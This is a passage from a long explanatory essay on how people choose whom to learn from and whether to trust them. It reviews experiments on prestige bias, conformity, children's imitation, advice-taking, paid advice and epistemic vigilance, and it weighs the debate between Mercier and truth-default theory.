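Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, studied what happens between these extremes. They put 800 people into groups of ten. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw 80 dots for one second and judged whether more were blue or yellow. The split was always 42 to 38. In 40 of the rounds, each person then had to choose a group member to copy. They could see how often the group had copied each member so far and how many of that member's last 1, 3, 5 or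 10 answers were right, with the number depending on the group.

When people had only one recent answer to go on, they gave prestige more than three times as much weight as accuracy. With five or ten answers, they gave it about 0.4 times as much weight as accuracy. The researchers estimated that the influence of prestige grew with the number of times someone had been copied, raised to the power of 2.76. Someone copied 20 times therefore had nearly seven times the influence of someone copied 10 times (2^2.76 ≈ 6.8), so a small lead could grow quickly.

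This did little harm in groups with good information, where the prestigious members tended to be accurate. In groups that saw only one recent answer, the link between prestige and accuracy was weak, and several people who were bad at the task became prestigious. These groups also relied on prestige the most. That was sensible for each person, because one answer is very weak evidence of anyone's ability, but the crowd they were following didn't know much more.

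Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed on whether people respect those with the most skill or knowledge. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that among the Tsimane of Bolivia, good hunters receive more respect, but another study found no link between a man's knowledge of medicinal plants and how often people named him as important. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, men with better reputations as hunters had better aim, more strength in drawing a bow and more knowledge of animal calls, but not better eyesight. Hunting skill may be easier to judge than knowledge of medicinal plants, since everybody can see who brings home meat, while the effects of a plant are less obvious.

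Frames whose consequences are slow to appear, such as political outlooks, are more like the plants. Prestige is a useful guide as long as somebody in the group can tell who is good. If nobody can, learners are copying each other's guesses, and the most admired thinker in a field may owe that position partly to having gained admirers early.

### Majorities and conformist transmission

Suppose 70% of villagers fish with method A and 30% with method B. A newcomer who copies one villager at random will adopt A with probability 0.7. If every newcomer does this, the share who use A will stay at 70% from one generation to the next, apart from chance variation. Most newcomers end up using the majority's method, but they have no special tendency to follow the majority.

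If 70% of villagers use A, conformist transmission means that a newcomer adopts A with a probability above 0.7. For example, the newcomer could look at three random villagers and do what most of them do. The probability that all three use A is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the probability that exactly two do is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the newcomer adopts A with a probability of 0.784. If everybody learns this way, the share who use A rises from 70% to 78%, then 88%, then 96%, and B almost disappears. A newcomer who adopts A with a probability of 0.6 also follows the majority more often than not, but the majority would shrink if everybody did this, which is the opposite of conformist transmission.

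This strategy strengthens whatever is already common, so it helps only if the more common method is better. If A is better, a newcomer who checks with three villagers has a 78% chance of learning it, compared with 70% for one who asks a single person. But if only 40% of the village use the better method, checking with three villagers lowers the chance from 40% to 35%. The size of a majority is also weaker evidence if its members copied each other. *Majority rules*, a review of how people use the opinions of groups, reports that people sometimes allow for this and sometimes overlook it.

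To detect conformist transmission, researchers have to vary the majority's share and see whether people's choices change by more than the share does. Showing that people often do what most others do isn't enough, since they may prefer the same option. In an experiment that Charles Efferson and colleagues published in 2008, some players responded disproportionately to the majority's share, while others mostly ignored the group's choices.

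The best-known experiments on conformity tested whether people would go along with a group that was obviously wrong. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other people in the room were working for Asch, and on certain rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the student's turn. Students went along with them about 37% of the time on those rounds, while people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. In a study published in 2023, Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people in Switzerland. Their participants gave the group's wrong answer 33% of the time, or 25% if they earned money for correct answers. When the group expressed a political opinion instead, participants went along with it 38% of the time.

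These results show that a group can get people to say things they would not say alone, but they don't show conformist transmission. Everyone else in the room gave the wrong answer, so a person who copied someone at random would have given it every time, whereas Asch's students resisted in nearly two-thirds of cases. Many of those who gave in said later that they had known the answer was wrong, or had assumed that the others must be right, and conformity fell when students could write their answers privately. Some of them had therefore only avoided standing out, without learning anything about the lines. Likewise, a person may repeat a political view in company without starting to see the world that way.

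### What children do

Children choose between sources from an early age. In a typical experiment, a three- or four-year-old watches two adults name familiar objects. One calls a ball a ball, and the other calls it a shoe. Each adult then gives a different name to an object the child has never seen, and the child tends to use the name from the adult who was right before. Chudek and colleagues cite several such studies, including one in which children generally preferred to learn from adults rather than other children, but preferred an accurate child to an inaccurate adult.

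Chudek and colleagues tested whether children also use prestige. They showed 23 children, about four years old on average, a video of two women playing with a toy in different ways while two bystanders watched only one of them for ten seconds. The video also showed each woman choosing between foods before the bystanders appeared, and between objects and drinks afterwards. The children then chose for themselves. The odds that a child would copy a woman were 2.4 times as high if the bystanders had watched her (95% interval 1.2 to 4.6). But when the researchers asked which woman was more popular, the children's answers were no better than chance.

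In a second study, the effect depended on what the bystanders had watched. If they had watched a woman use objects, children copied her use of objects more, but not her choice of food. The reverse was true of a woman they had watched expressing food preferences. This is evidence against the idea that prestige in one area carries over to all others. But the studies were small, and the children knew only what the bystanders had watched each woman do, while people in a village know much more about their best hunter than how well he hunts.

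Burdett, Lucas and colleagues (2016), in *Do Children Copy an Expert or a Majority?*, made children choose between two good cues, expertise and majority behavior. The children were visitors to Edinburgh Zoo aged four to seven. In the first experiment, 44 children watched one woman solve three wooden puzzles and another fail at them. The women then opened a new box in different ways, and the video stopped before showing whether either method had worked. Most children copied the woman who had solved the puzzles.

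In the second experiment, 80 children chose between the method of a competent person and the method of a larger group whose skill they had not seen. The children had no single preference overall, but each child tended to follow either the expert on both boxes or the majority on both. It made little difference whether the researchers presented the task as a way to get a prize or as a matter of the right way to do things. Two boxes are too few to show that a child has a lasting style, and Burdett and colleagues note that the children came from an individualist culture. Still, an average across children could have hidden that they were using different rules.

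Children are less selective about which details they copy. Copying steps that do nothing towards the goal is called over-imitation. In an experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005), an adult made some pointless pokes with a stick before getting a reward out of a box. When the box was transparent and the pokes visibly did nothing, young chimpanzees mostly left them out, but children of three and four still copied them.

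Two studies that Jiménez and Mesoudi review tested whether children over-imitate some people more than others. In one, five-year-olds copied pointless actions more often when their head teacher performed them than when a researcher or a stranger did. But a head teacher is also familiar to the children and has authority over them. In the other, children aged two to seven over-imitated unfamiliar women equally, whether or not the women were successful or had attracted attention. Over-imitation increased with age, which simple confusion doesn't easily explain.

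So children may be selective when choosing between people to copy, but copy everything once they are watching someone. That would suit practices like manioc processing. Alternatively, they may copy the odd steps because they take them as a rule of the game or want to please the adult.

### Adults copy less than would pay

In Brand and colleagues' quiz, people who copied more scored higher in the versions where they could see scores or reliable prestige. Yet 155 of the 225 people copied on fewer than ten questions, and 68 of these never copied. Only 19 copied on more than half of the questions, and one of them copied on 96. Many of the others could probably have raised their scores by copying more.

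Experiments on advice find the same thing. Typically, a person estimates some number, such as the height of a building, sees somebody else's estimate and can then revise their own. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 346 results from 53 articles. On average, people moved 39% of the way towards the advice. If both people are equally accurate and make independent errors, they should move halfway, because averaging the two estimates partly cancels the errors.

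How much this costs depends on what lies behind the average. If each person's error has a variance of 1, someone who moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the advice ends up with a variance of

(1 − *w*)² + *w*²

The variance is 0.50 when the weight *w* on the advice is 0.5 and 0.52 when *w* is 0.39, so people who always moved 39% of the way would lose very little. But people could also move 39% of the way on average by ignoring the advice 22% of the time and moving halfway the rest of the time. Their variance would average 0.22 × 1 + 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.61, and they would miss more than a fifth of the possible gain. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports experiments in which people missed 13% of the possible gain on average, and between 2% and 28% depending on the case.

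In the same experiments, people went on discounting advice even when they knew how accurate they and their adviser were, which counts against the explanation that they overrate themselves. Perhaps they distrust advice because the adviser may have other interests. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* defends a version of this view. Other people sometimes have a reason to deceive, a risk that doesn't arise when a person relies on their own eyes, so it can be sensible to lean towards one's own opinion unless there is a reason to trust the source or a good argument for its claim.

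*Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* (Watson and Morgan, 2024) tested this question with an online game for two players. Both answered the same questions. After a first attempt, the second player saw either the first player's advice or, by "spying", the answer the first player had actually given. The first player could lie when giving advice, but their actual answer could be wrong only by mistake. Depending on the group, the players gained by helping each other, gained by beating each other, or had no stake in each other's results.

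When the players were competing, advice was least honest and the second players were least influenced by what they saw. Most second players preferred to spy when given the choice. People therefore respond to the risk of dishonesty. Spying influenced the second players more than advice when they had no choice about what they saw, but less when they could choose, which did not fit the prediction. This may be because a minority who liked advice chose it and followed it closely whatever the incentives.

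Watson and Morgan's experiment shows that distrust can reduce copying, but not that it explains the original puzzle. The people in Brand and colleagues' quiz saw real answers from strangers who gained nothing by misleading them. Fear of dishonesty could explain their behaviour only if they were cautious out of habit, even where caution was no use. That is plausible but hard to test.

Cruz y Celis Peniche (2026), in *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information*, tested one possible source of distrust, that people see what they learn from others as riskier. In a game, 240 British adults learned which of two crops paid better, either by growing them or by watching other players' results. They then chose repeatedly between their favourite crop, whose yield varied, and a crop with a certain payoff. If social information seemed riskier, those who had watched other players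 should have chosen the certain payoff more often, but they didn't do so consistently. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, though, and participants had little reason to suspect the other players, who were anonymous figures on a screen. The experiment also measured people's willingness to take risks after learning, not whether they would choose to copy.

Cruz y Celis Peniche suspects a simpler reason, which is that exploring is more fun. In many earlier experiments people got to play only if they learned alone, whereas in the farming game both groups had something to do. Similarly, in a pilot study by Brand and colleagues, people seemed reluctant to press a button marked "copy" because it felt like cheating. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* offers an evolutionary explanation, in which people who think for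 themselves are wrong more often but gain influence because others want to hear independent opinions.

A laboratory quiz may also be a poor guide to how much people copy in everyday life. An adult who answers a geography question alone is already using knowledge that came almost entirely from other people, so the experiments measure only how people use one more opinion.

### Evolved capacities or learned skills

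Researchers disagree about where these strategies come from. On one side, the handbook chapter *Cultural evolution* (2015) describes humans as "an evolved cultural species". On this view, natural selection gave people both the ability to learn from others and rules for doing it well. Chudek and colleagues think a preference for prestigious people is a good candidate for such a rule. In any society where people copy selectively, those who attract attention will tend to be more skilled than average, so the preference would have helped learners in every generation, whatever the local skills were.

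In a related theory, natural pedagogy, Gergely Csibra and György Gergely argue that evolution has prepared infants to notice when somebody is addressing them, through eye contact, their name or the sing-song voice that adults use with babies. Infants then expect to learn something that holds generally, so if an adult catches a baby's eye and points at a cup, the baby expects to learn about cups in general. Atsushi Senju and Csibra reported in 2008 that six-month-olds followed an adult's glance towards an object only if she had first looked at them or spoken to them in that voice. In 2014, Joanna Szufnarowska and colleagues found that babies followed the glance just as well if the adult had first shivered, so babies may follow a glance whenever the adult has first got their attention.

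The psychologist Cecilia Heyes takes the other side in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She thinks that genes give human infants fairly modest advantages, such as more interest in faces and voices, more tolerance of other people and a powerful general ability to learn. Children then learn much of the rest from the people around them, including how to imitate and the deliberate rules they use to decide whom to learn from. She compares these skills to reading. Skilled readers recognise words quickly and automatically, and use particular parts of the brain to do it, but writing is much too recent for natural selection to have produced an instinct for reading. A mental skill can therefore look like an adaptation even though people learned it.

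Reading shows that a good fit between a skill and its task is weak evidence about whether the skill evolved or was learned. For their study of the dots, Morgan and colleagues also ran a computer simulation in which sensitivity to prestige evolved over 5,000 generations. It settled at around 3, close to the 2.76 they measured in people, and they took this as a sign that the sensitivity is an evolved adaptation. But adults who had spent decades learning how far popular people can be trusted might well end up near the same value. The simulation also wrongly predicted that people would always give prestige more weight than accuracy.

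Evidence from very young infants would be more useful, because they have had less time to learn. A three-year-old who copies the woman the bystanders watched has had thousands of hours to notice that looking where others look is worthwhile. Imitation was once strong evidence for the evolutionary side, because researchers in the 1970s reported that newborns copied adults who stuck out their tongues. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) followed 106 babies through their first nine weeks and found no reliable imitation of any of the 11 gestures they tested. This supports Heyes's view of imitation, but it doesn't settle where the rules about whom to copy come from.

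Comparing societies would help too. If the strategies are adaptations, they should develop similarly wherever children grow up among people who know more than they do. If children learn them, the strategies should vary with how adults treat children and whom the society rewards. Jiménez and Mesoudi found little ethnographic evidence that people prefer to copy prestigious individuals, although they note that earlier anthropologists may not have been looking for it.

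A more direct test would compare how infants learn from a person and from an object. Infants could find a toy by following either a woman whom others watch or a coloured light, with both right equally often. If infants in societies with very different ways of raising children trusted the woman more from the start, or learned faster from her, they would probably have some special preparation for learning from people. If they treated both alike until experience taught them otherwise, a general ability to learn would be enough to explain their choices. Adults wouldn't be a fair test because they have already spent a lifetime with people.

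Both sides could be partly right. People might have evolved an interest in whatever others are looking at, while children learn from their own society to listen to a doctor about medicine but not about cars. The more of this judgment is learned rather than evolved, the more teaching could help people choose their sources better.

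## Judging whether a source is competent and honest

A newcomer to a harbour can copy the best skipper's net without his help. But if she asks him where the fish are, he may be wrong because they moved last night, or he may know where they went and not want to share the bay.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have a set of mental mechanisms for checking communicated information and the people who provide it. They call this checking epistemic vigilance. In their account, a reliable informant must be competent, which means having genuine information, and benevolent, which means intending to share it with this particular listener. Both can change with the subject and the situation. One of their examples is a friend who is reliable on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one herself.

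### Why communication needs checking

Their case for vigilance starts from evolution and runs roughly like this:

1. Listeners gain from communication, because other people know things that they don't.
2. Speakers' interests rarely match their listeners' exactly, so it sometimes pays a speaker to mislead.
3. If listeners believed everything, speakers would mislead them so often that listening would no longer pay, and people would stop doing it.
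4. People have not stopped. They depend on communication more than any other animal does.
5. So listeners must check what they hear well enough to make listening worthwhile on average.

Suppose a true tip about the fish gains the listener 1 point and a false one sets the listener back 4 points. Believing every tip then benefits the listener only if more than four in five are true. A listener who rejects half of the false tips and none of the true ones benefits as long as more than two in three of the tips offered are true. Checking therefore makes communication possible where blind trust would leave the listener worse off.

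The third step draws on an older theory of animal signals. Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, explained it in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. Only a fit gazelle can do this, so the dogs can rely on the signal and look for easier prey. A human foetus has no honest way to signal how much food it needs. According to Mercier, mother and foetus both produce huge amounts of hormones in a tug-of-war, and she ends up giving about as much as she would have given anyway. Talk is more like the hormones, since anyone can claim that the fish are in the north bay. People whose interests differ can therefore inform each other through talk only if something other than the words keeps speakers honest.

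Speakers may be honest for reasons other than listeners' checking. They often have no reason to lie, for instance when they teach their own children or work together on a task, and Sperber and his colleagues note that the truth is usually easier to manage than a lie. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian questioned the basic tenets of their theory in a paper on receiver vigilance and speaker honesty. Sperber replied in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (2013) that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of their listeners' vigilance.

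"Epistemic Vigilance" (Sperber et al., 2010) compares listening to walking down a crowded street. People stroll without fear of collision, but they also keep track of where others are heading, mostly without noticing. It would be a mistake to conclude from the lack of collisions that nobody needs to look. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows why the theory is hard to test. Whether listeners monitor speakers or simply trust them, we would expect most speech to be honest and listeners to seldom seem to be checking it. A better test would keep the speaker's gain from lying fixed and vary only whether the listener can find out. If Sperber is right, speakers should lie more when they know that nobody can check.

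The argument also leaves open how good the checking is. It requires only that listeners gain on average in the conditions under which the capacity evolved, and they could do so while making many mistakes.

### The source and the content

When a builder tells a buyer that a house is damp, she can check the source by asking whether he has been inside and whether he sells damp-proofing. She can check the content by comparing the claim with what she already believes about the house, such as its age and the smell in the hall. Some claims need only a check of their content. The sentence "I am mute" is false when said aloud, however trustworthy the speaker is, and the validity of a proof doesn't depend on the honesty of the person presenting it.

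Sperber and his colleagues think that checking content takes little extra effort, because understanding a claim already brings the relevant beliefs to mind. To understand the claim that there is an elephant in the garden, a listener has to think about elephants and gardens, and the claim then looks unlikely. Whether the listener accepts an unlikely claim depends on the source. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant round the corner, the listener can ignore him. If a man who looks about 22 gives his age as 29, the listener will probably believe him and correct the first impression. When a trusted speaker contradicts a belief the listener is confident of, the listener has to revise either the belief or their trust in the speaker.

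A speaker can also offer a doubtful listener an argument. In an example from the 2010 paper, Andy remarks to Barbara that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days, and she answers that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy might not have believed her if she had simply told him that Steve has a girlfriend there, but he can judge for himself what the visits suggest. He still has to believe her about the visits, so an argument reduces how much the listener relies on the speaker without removing that reliance. The federal judges who heard Armen Alchian's story about clearing the smog from Los Angeles could likewise follow his reasoning about rents themselves, but they had to take his word for the figure of $20 a month.

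People can check an argument more carefully when they distrust its source. *Beware of vested interests* describes an experiment by Copeland and colleagues in which people judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. For example, if some married people are skiers and all skiers play tennis, it follows that some tennis players are married. The conclusions came from either a respected member of the community or a corrupt local politician. People were better at spotting faulty conclusions from the politician, and about equally good at judging sound ones from either source. This helps against liars, but it also means that people are less likely to notice bad reasoning in somebody they admire.

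### Inferring knowledge from one answer

People often judge competence from poor evidence. In a study by Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov, participants who saw a face for a tenth of a second rated its trustworthiness much as others did with no time limit (a correlation of 0.73). This shows how quickly such impressions form, not whether they are accurate. Eye contact also influences judgments of competence, although it is unrelated to actual competence.

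A person's record on similar tasks is better evidence, but its value depends on how hard the tasks were. A correct answer to an easy question or a wrong answer to a very hard one reveals little about an informant, since most people would have done the same. In *Who knows what?*, Marius Mercier, Olivier Morin and colleagues (2026) modelled how an ideal reasoner would handle such evidence and compared the model with what people do.

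The model gives each person a level of knowledge, θ, and each question a difficulty, β, on the same scale. Before seeing any answers, the observer expects θ to follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The chance of a correct answer is

Φ((θ − β) / ε)

where Φ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and equals one half when the person's knowledge exactly matches the difficulty. The term ε stands for luck and lapses of attention. The larger it is, the less any single answer reveals. After seeing an answer, the observer updates the estimate of θ by Bayes' rule.

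The researchers measured a question's difficulty by how many people would fail to answer it correctly. The table below gives the change in the average estimate of θ after one answer, calculated with the values they fixed for their third study (a mean of 0.15, a variance of 0.65 and an ε of 0.7). For comparison, the standard deviation of knowledge in the population is about 0.8.

| Question | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
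|---|---|---|
| Easy (20% of people get it wrong) | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Hard (80% of people get it wrong) | +1.01 | −0.14 |

A right answer to the hard question raises the estimate about eleven times as much as a right answer to the easy one. Failing the easy question lowers the estimate more than failing the hard one.

The first study reanalysed an experiment by Dubourg and colleagues with 848 Americans. Each participant learned that a stranger had correctly answered one trivia question about the solar system, American history or superheroes, such as "How old is the Sun?" They then predicted whether the stranger would correctly answer each of 14 other questions on the same subject. Afterwards they took the quiz themselves, so the researchers could calculate how often people who know one answer also know another.

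The average predictions accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in these true rates across 630 pairs of questions. The Bayesian model accounted for 90% of the variation in the average predictions. Two simpler rules accounted for less of it. One ignored luck, assuming that a person who answered correctly knew at least enough to match the question's difficulty and that every level of knowledge above that was equally likely. It accounted for 59%. The other placed the person's knowledge a fixed distance above the difficulty of the question they had answered, and accounted for 39%.

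In the second study, 772 people made the same kind of prediction, but on average they learned half the time that the stranger had answered the question wrong. Their predictions were again close to the true rates, and the model accounted for 89% of the variation in them, compared with 36% and 56% for the simpler rules.

In the third study, 296 participants saw a stranger's answer to one question, then chose which of six further questions would reveal most about the stranger's knowledge. The ideal choice is a question that the stranger has a roughly even chance of getting right, because either result is then informative. People modestly favoured the more informative questions, with the odds of choosing a question rising by 24% for each standard deviation increase in its expected information. A cruder rule fitted their choices marginally better than the model did. Under this rule, people pick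 a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. However, the rule does not explain why people also asked harder questions when the one they had already seen was hard. Several of the six options were almost equally informative, so the task was a weak test of whether people can find the best one.

Participants judged competence well from very little evidence, but the experimenters did the hardest part for them by telling them whether the stranger's answer was right. Someone who wants to learn economics from a neighbour doesn't have this information, and may mistake a fluent wrong answer for a right one. Observers also need to know which questions are hard. Even the 30% of participants who scored lowest on the quiz judged difficulty well, so a person can recognise a hard question without knowing the answer. That might not extend to technical subjects, where some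 questions sound much easier than they are. The studies also don't show how far people extend an impression of competence to other subjects, because participants always made predictions about the same subject as the answer they had observed.

### Inferring motives from payments

An informant who knows the answer may still not share it. Hugo Mercier gives the example of playing poker against his brother. He trusts his brother in general, but would ignore his advice to fold.

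Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, model a speaker who cares partly about the listener and partly about themselves. The speaker favours whatever advice leads to the highest value of

λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's own reward

where λ is the speaker's benevolence. A speaker with λ = 1 considers only the listener, and one with λ = 0 considers only themselves.

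In a simplified case, a bad credit card will cost the listener $50 in fees, and the adviser gets a bonus if the listener signs up. If the adviser stays quiet, neither gains or loses anything. Recommending the card is worth −50λ + (1 − λ) × bonus to the adviser, where λ is the weight the adviser gives to the listener's payoff. This is positive whenever λ is below bonus / (bonus + 50). With a $10 bonus, only an adviser with λ below about 0.17 would recommend the bad card. With $100 the limit is 0.67, and with $1,000 it is 0.95. A bonus can therefore tempt a stranger without tempting a close friend, but a large enough one could tempt almost anybody. In the researchers' own model, a higher value makes a recommendation more likely instead of certain.

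The listener reasons backwards from the advice. Suppose half of all cards are good, and every adviser recommends a good card. They differ in how often they recommend a bad one:

| Adviser | Recommends a bad card | Likelihood ratio | Chance the card is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | 20% of the time, by mistake | 5 | 0.83 |
| Paid, 80% likely to ignore the payment | 36% | 2.8 | 0.74 |
| Paid and selfish | Always | 1 | 0.50 |

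The 36% comes from an 80% chance that the adviser behaves like the unpaid one and a 20% chance that they recommend everything (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1). The selfish adviser is like the estate agent who would call almost any house dry. They would recommend any card for the payment, so their recommendation leaves the chance that the card is good at one half.

The listener also learns about the adviser from a recommendation, because an adviser who ignores payments recommends 60% of all cards, while a selfish one recommends them all. After one recommendation, the listener's confidence that this adviser ignores payments should therefore fall from 80% to about 71%.

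The first experiment had 626 American adults. In one scenario, a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner recommended a credit card and would receive nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. Two other scenarios used the same design for a house purchase and a doctor's prescription. Participants also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how attractive each payment was, and the researchers used these ratings as inputs to the model.

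People trusted advice less as the payment grew, and the payment mattered less when the adviser was closer to them. Across the 16 combinations of adviser and payment, the model's average predictions correlated with people's average judgments at 0.96 for the credit card, 0.94 for the house and 0.99 for the prescription. Individuals varied considerably, and the correlation for a single participant averaged about 0.60.

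The high figures are weaker support for the model than they suggest, because a simple rule that subtracts the payment from the adviser's benevolence explained people's judgments just as well overall (31.9% of the variation, against 31.7% for the model). The rule did worse only at predicting how the effect of a larger payment shrinks when the adviser is more caring.

To separate the two, the researchers ran a second experiment with 555 adults, in which what was good for the adviser was also good for the listener. The adviser and the new cardholder now split the referral bonus equally. Houses with high commissions were good houses that the owner had to sell urgently at a steep discount, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success with patients. The simple rule still predicts that a larger payment lowers trust, but participants rated the recommendation more highly as the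 payment rose, as the model predicts. The correlation between the model's predictions and participants' average judgments was 0.96 in each scenario.

The result rules out a fixed habit of discounting everyone who gets paid, at least among these participants. But the researchers left out 83 people who had not understood that the payments went together, and anyone who distrusts all paid advice on principle might well be among them. In the credit card scenario, the listener's half of a $1,000 bonus makes the card a better deal even if the adviser's opinion is worth nothing, so people could rate the card more highly without trusting the adviser more. The doctor scenario is less ambiguous, because there the payment is evidence of the doctor's skill. People could also have switched between two simple rules, subtracting the payment when interests conflict and adding it when they coincide. Oktar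 and colleagues accept this possibility, but point out that choosing the right rule for the situation would itself approximate their model.

### Whether people are gullible

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) and elsewhere, Hugo Mercier argues from research of this kind that people are hard to fool and err mostly by trusting too little. On his account, the caution people show towards advice also protects them from most other persuasion. *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (Mercier, 2021) concludes that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising nearly always fail to change people's minds.

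Truth-default theory, developed by the communication scholar Timothy Levine, starts from the opposite assumption, that people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. Levine (2021) writes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that people who are not suspicious correctly believe honest messages but also fall for lies.

An experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues seemed to support a default of this sort. Participants read supposed facts about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When something distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed each one first and needed effort to reject it. But the participants had no reason to care whether these statements were true. When Uri Hasson and colleagues repeated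 the procedure with statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic belief disappeared.

The evidence on lie detection is harder for Mercier to dismiss. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* reports that people judging by a speaker's behaviour tell lies from truths with 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and catch fewer than half of the lies. These figures would result, for example, if people believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. An impression of honesty would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15, too weak to be much use. Sperber and his colleagues accept that people are poor at detecting lies, even with training and even when the liars are three years old.

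If most people are honest, someone with so little skill at judging honesty does better to believe everyone. If 95 statements in 100 are true, a listener who believes them all is right 95 times. A listener who judges each speaker's manner, with the accuracy just described, is right about 60 times. This is why truth-default theorists consider the default sensible.

Defenders of vigilance reply that a speaker's manner is the wrong place to look for signs of lying. Laboratory studies typically have people judge strangers without the knowledge they would use elsewhere. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* notes that accuracy improves when people know the situation or have information about the context, and Levine agrees that careful thought helps when the content of a message gives clues. A buyer who can't tell from a salesman's face whether he is lying may still know that he works on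 commission. *In Trust We Trust* adds that people are more vigilant when more is at stake. It also infers from trust's survival that trust must be discriminating, but this repeats the evolutionary argument without independently supporting it.

After these replies, the two positions are closer than they first appear, since both allow for trust most of the time and suspicion when something seems wrong. Sperber and his colleagues ask how people could recognise a reason for suspicion unless they were already watching for one. Levine's side could answer that people notice some reasons, such as a story that contradicts itself, without watching for them. The remaining question is how much low-level monitoring people do when nothing unusual has happened, and studies that ask people to look for lies can't answer it.

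*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* reports a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants that seems to favour Mercier, since people rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. However, asking people whether a claim is true may itself put them on guard. People also tend to find a claim more believable after repeated exposure, whether or not it is true, a mistake that seems unlikely in a listener who checks every claim carefully.

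Mercier also reinterprets well-known demonstrations of obedience. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale, a scientist asked people to give a stranger seemingly dangerous electric shocks, and about 60% continued to the highest voltage. Among those who had no doubt that the shocks were real, about a quarter did. This weakens the usual lesson about obedience, but participants reported their doubts only afterwards, when those who had gone to the highest voltage had good reason to remember suspecting a trick.

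Popular false beliefs are a more general difficulty for Mercier's view. He answers that people hold most of them reflectively, meaning they sincerely accept them but do not act on them much. For example, someone who believes that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 will say so in public without worrying that the CIA will kill them, whereas someone who has seen their boss shredding documents keeps quiet out of fear. Mercier thinks people check reflective beliefs less carefully because a mistake would do them little harm.

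The anthropologist Pascal Boyer suggests that people spread divisive rumours partly because the rumours divide people. In *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, a 2011 blog post, he notes that someone who accepts homeopathy on thin evidence will want better evidence when choosing a dishwasher. He distinguishes communication that is useful because it is accurate from communication that is useful because it reveals who is on whose side. A rumour that the government invented crack cocaine to kill Black Americans gives the listener no new reason to avoid the drug, but a listener who agrees with it moves closer to the speaker, and one who scoffs shows that they don't belong with the speaker.

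Mercier welcomed the idea in a comment under the post. He added that one conversation can serve both purposes, so it might be better to think of separate mental mechanisms that people use to different degrees. He has since used a related idea of Boyer's, "burning bridges", to explain why recruits to radical groups say things that appal everyone else. Once they have offended their families and colleagues, the group knows that they have nowhere else to go. Boyer's theory therefore supplements Mercier's more than it refutes it. But it does imply a limit to what vigilance can achieve, because checking whether a claim is true doesn't help a listener who mainly wants to know whom it pleases.

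Mercier's view risks becoming impossible to refute if every false belief that survives can be explained as reflective or as a show of loyalty. One test is what people do about a belief. Boyer's main example is the movement that blamed vaccines for autism. Some of the scientists its followers trusted sold expensive, untested and dangerous treatments, including painful testosterone injections. A parent who bought one for a child was paying a high price to act on the belief, which loyalty to the group does not explain well. Mercier argues that vaccine sceptics heard the correct account and rejected it, so their problem is too much distrust. But they also trusted the wrong people, which is a failure of vigilance too.

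Ordinary fraud raises a similar problem. Mercier opens his book with the story of how he once gave €20 to a man who posed as a doctor with a lost wallet. He explains that the rest of the story followed once he accepted that the man was a doctor, and that it is awkward to call someone a fraud to their face. The *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* on the website Traditions of Conflict accepts that people are not especially gullible, but replies that this awkwardness is what makes deception common, and that people are easy to deceive when a claim fits what they already think. Vigilance may even lead deceivers to use more elaborate methods, as in societies where shamans compete with ever more impressive performances. These points seem right, and they are compatible with the evolutionary argument, which requires only that listening to others benefits people on average.

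*Belief*, a philosophical paper, combines the two pictures, describing people as remarkably gullible but still able to reject information that is implausible or comes from a doubtful source. This view fits the evidence better than either extreme.

The studies of paid advice can't settle the dispute because they were vignette studies, in which people read about an imaginary situation and report how they would judge it. Oktar and colleagues told participants exactly how much each adviser stood to gain and asked every participant about all the payments in turn, which made it obvious that the payment was supposed to matter. Both Mercier and Levine could expect people to become suspicious under those conditions. In real life, advisers rarely announce their commission, so listeners have to think of it themselves. The participants also lost nothing if they judged badly, and all were adults in the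 United States who had signed up for online studies.

Watson and Morgan's game came closer to real advice because players could gain by lying to each other, but they too knew the rules. To test whether people look for motives unprompted, researchers could have them make a real purchase on the advice of several salespeople, some on commission, and list the commissions on a page that takes a few seconds to open. Levine's theory implies that most buyers would open the page only if something about the advice seemed odd. If many opened it even when nothing seemed odd, and more did so as the price rose, that would be good evidence for Mercier's view.

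## Relying on many sources and on experts

A buyer who doubts one builder's report of damp can ask four more builders. If all five report damp, she will probably feel sure, but how sure she should be depends on how they came to agree.

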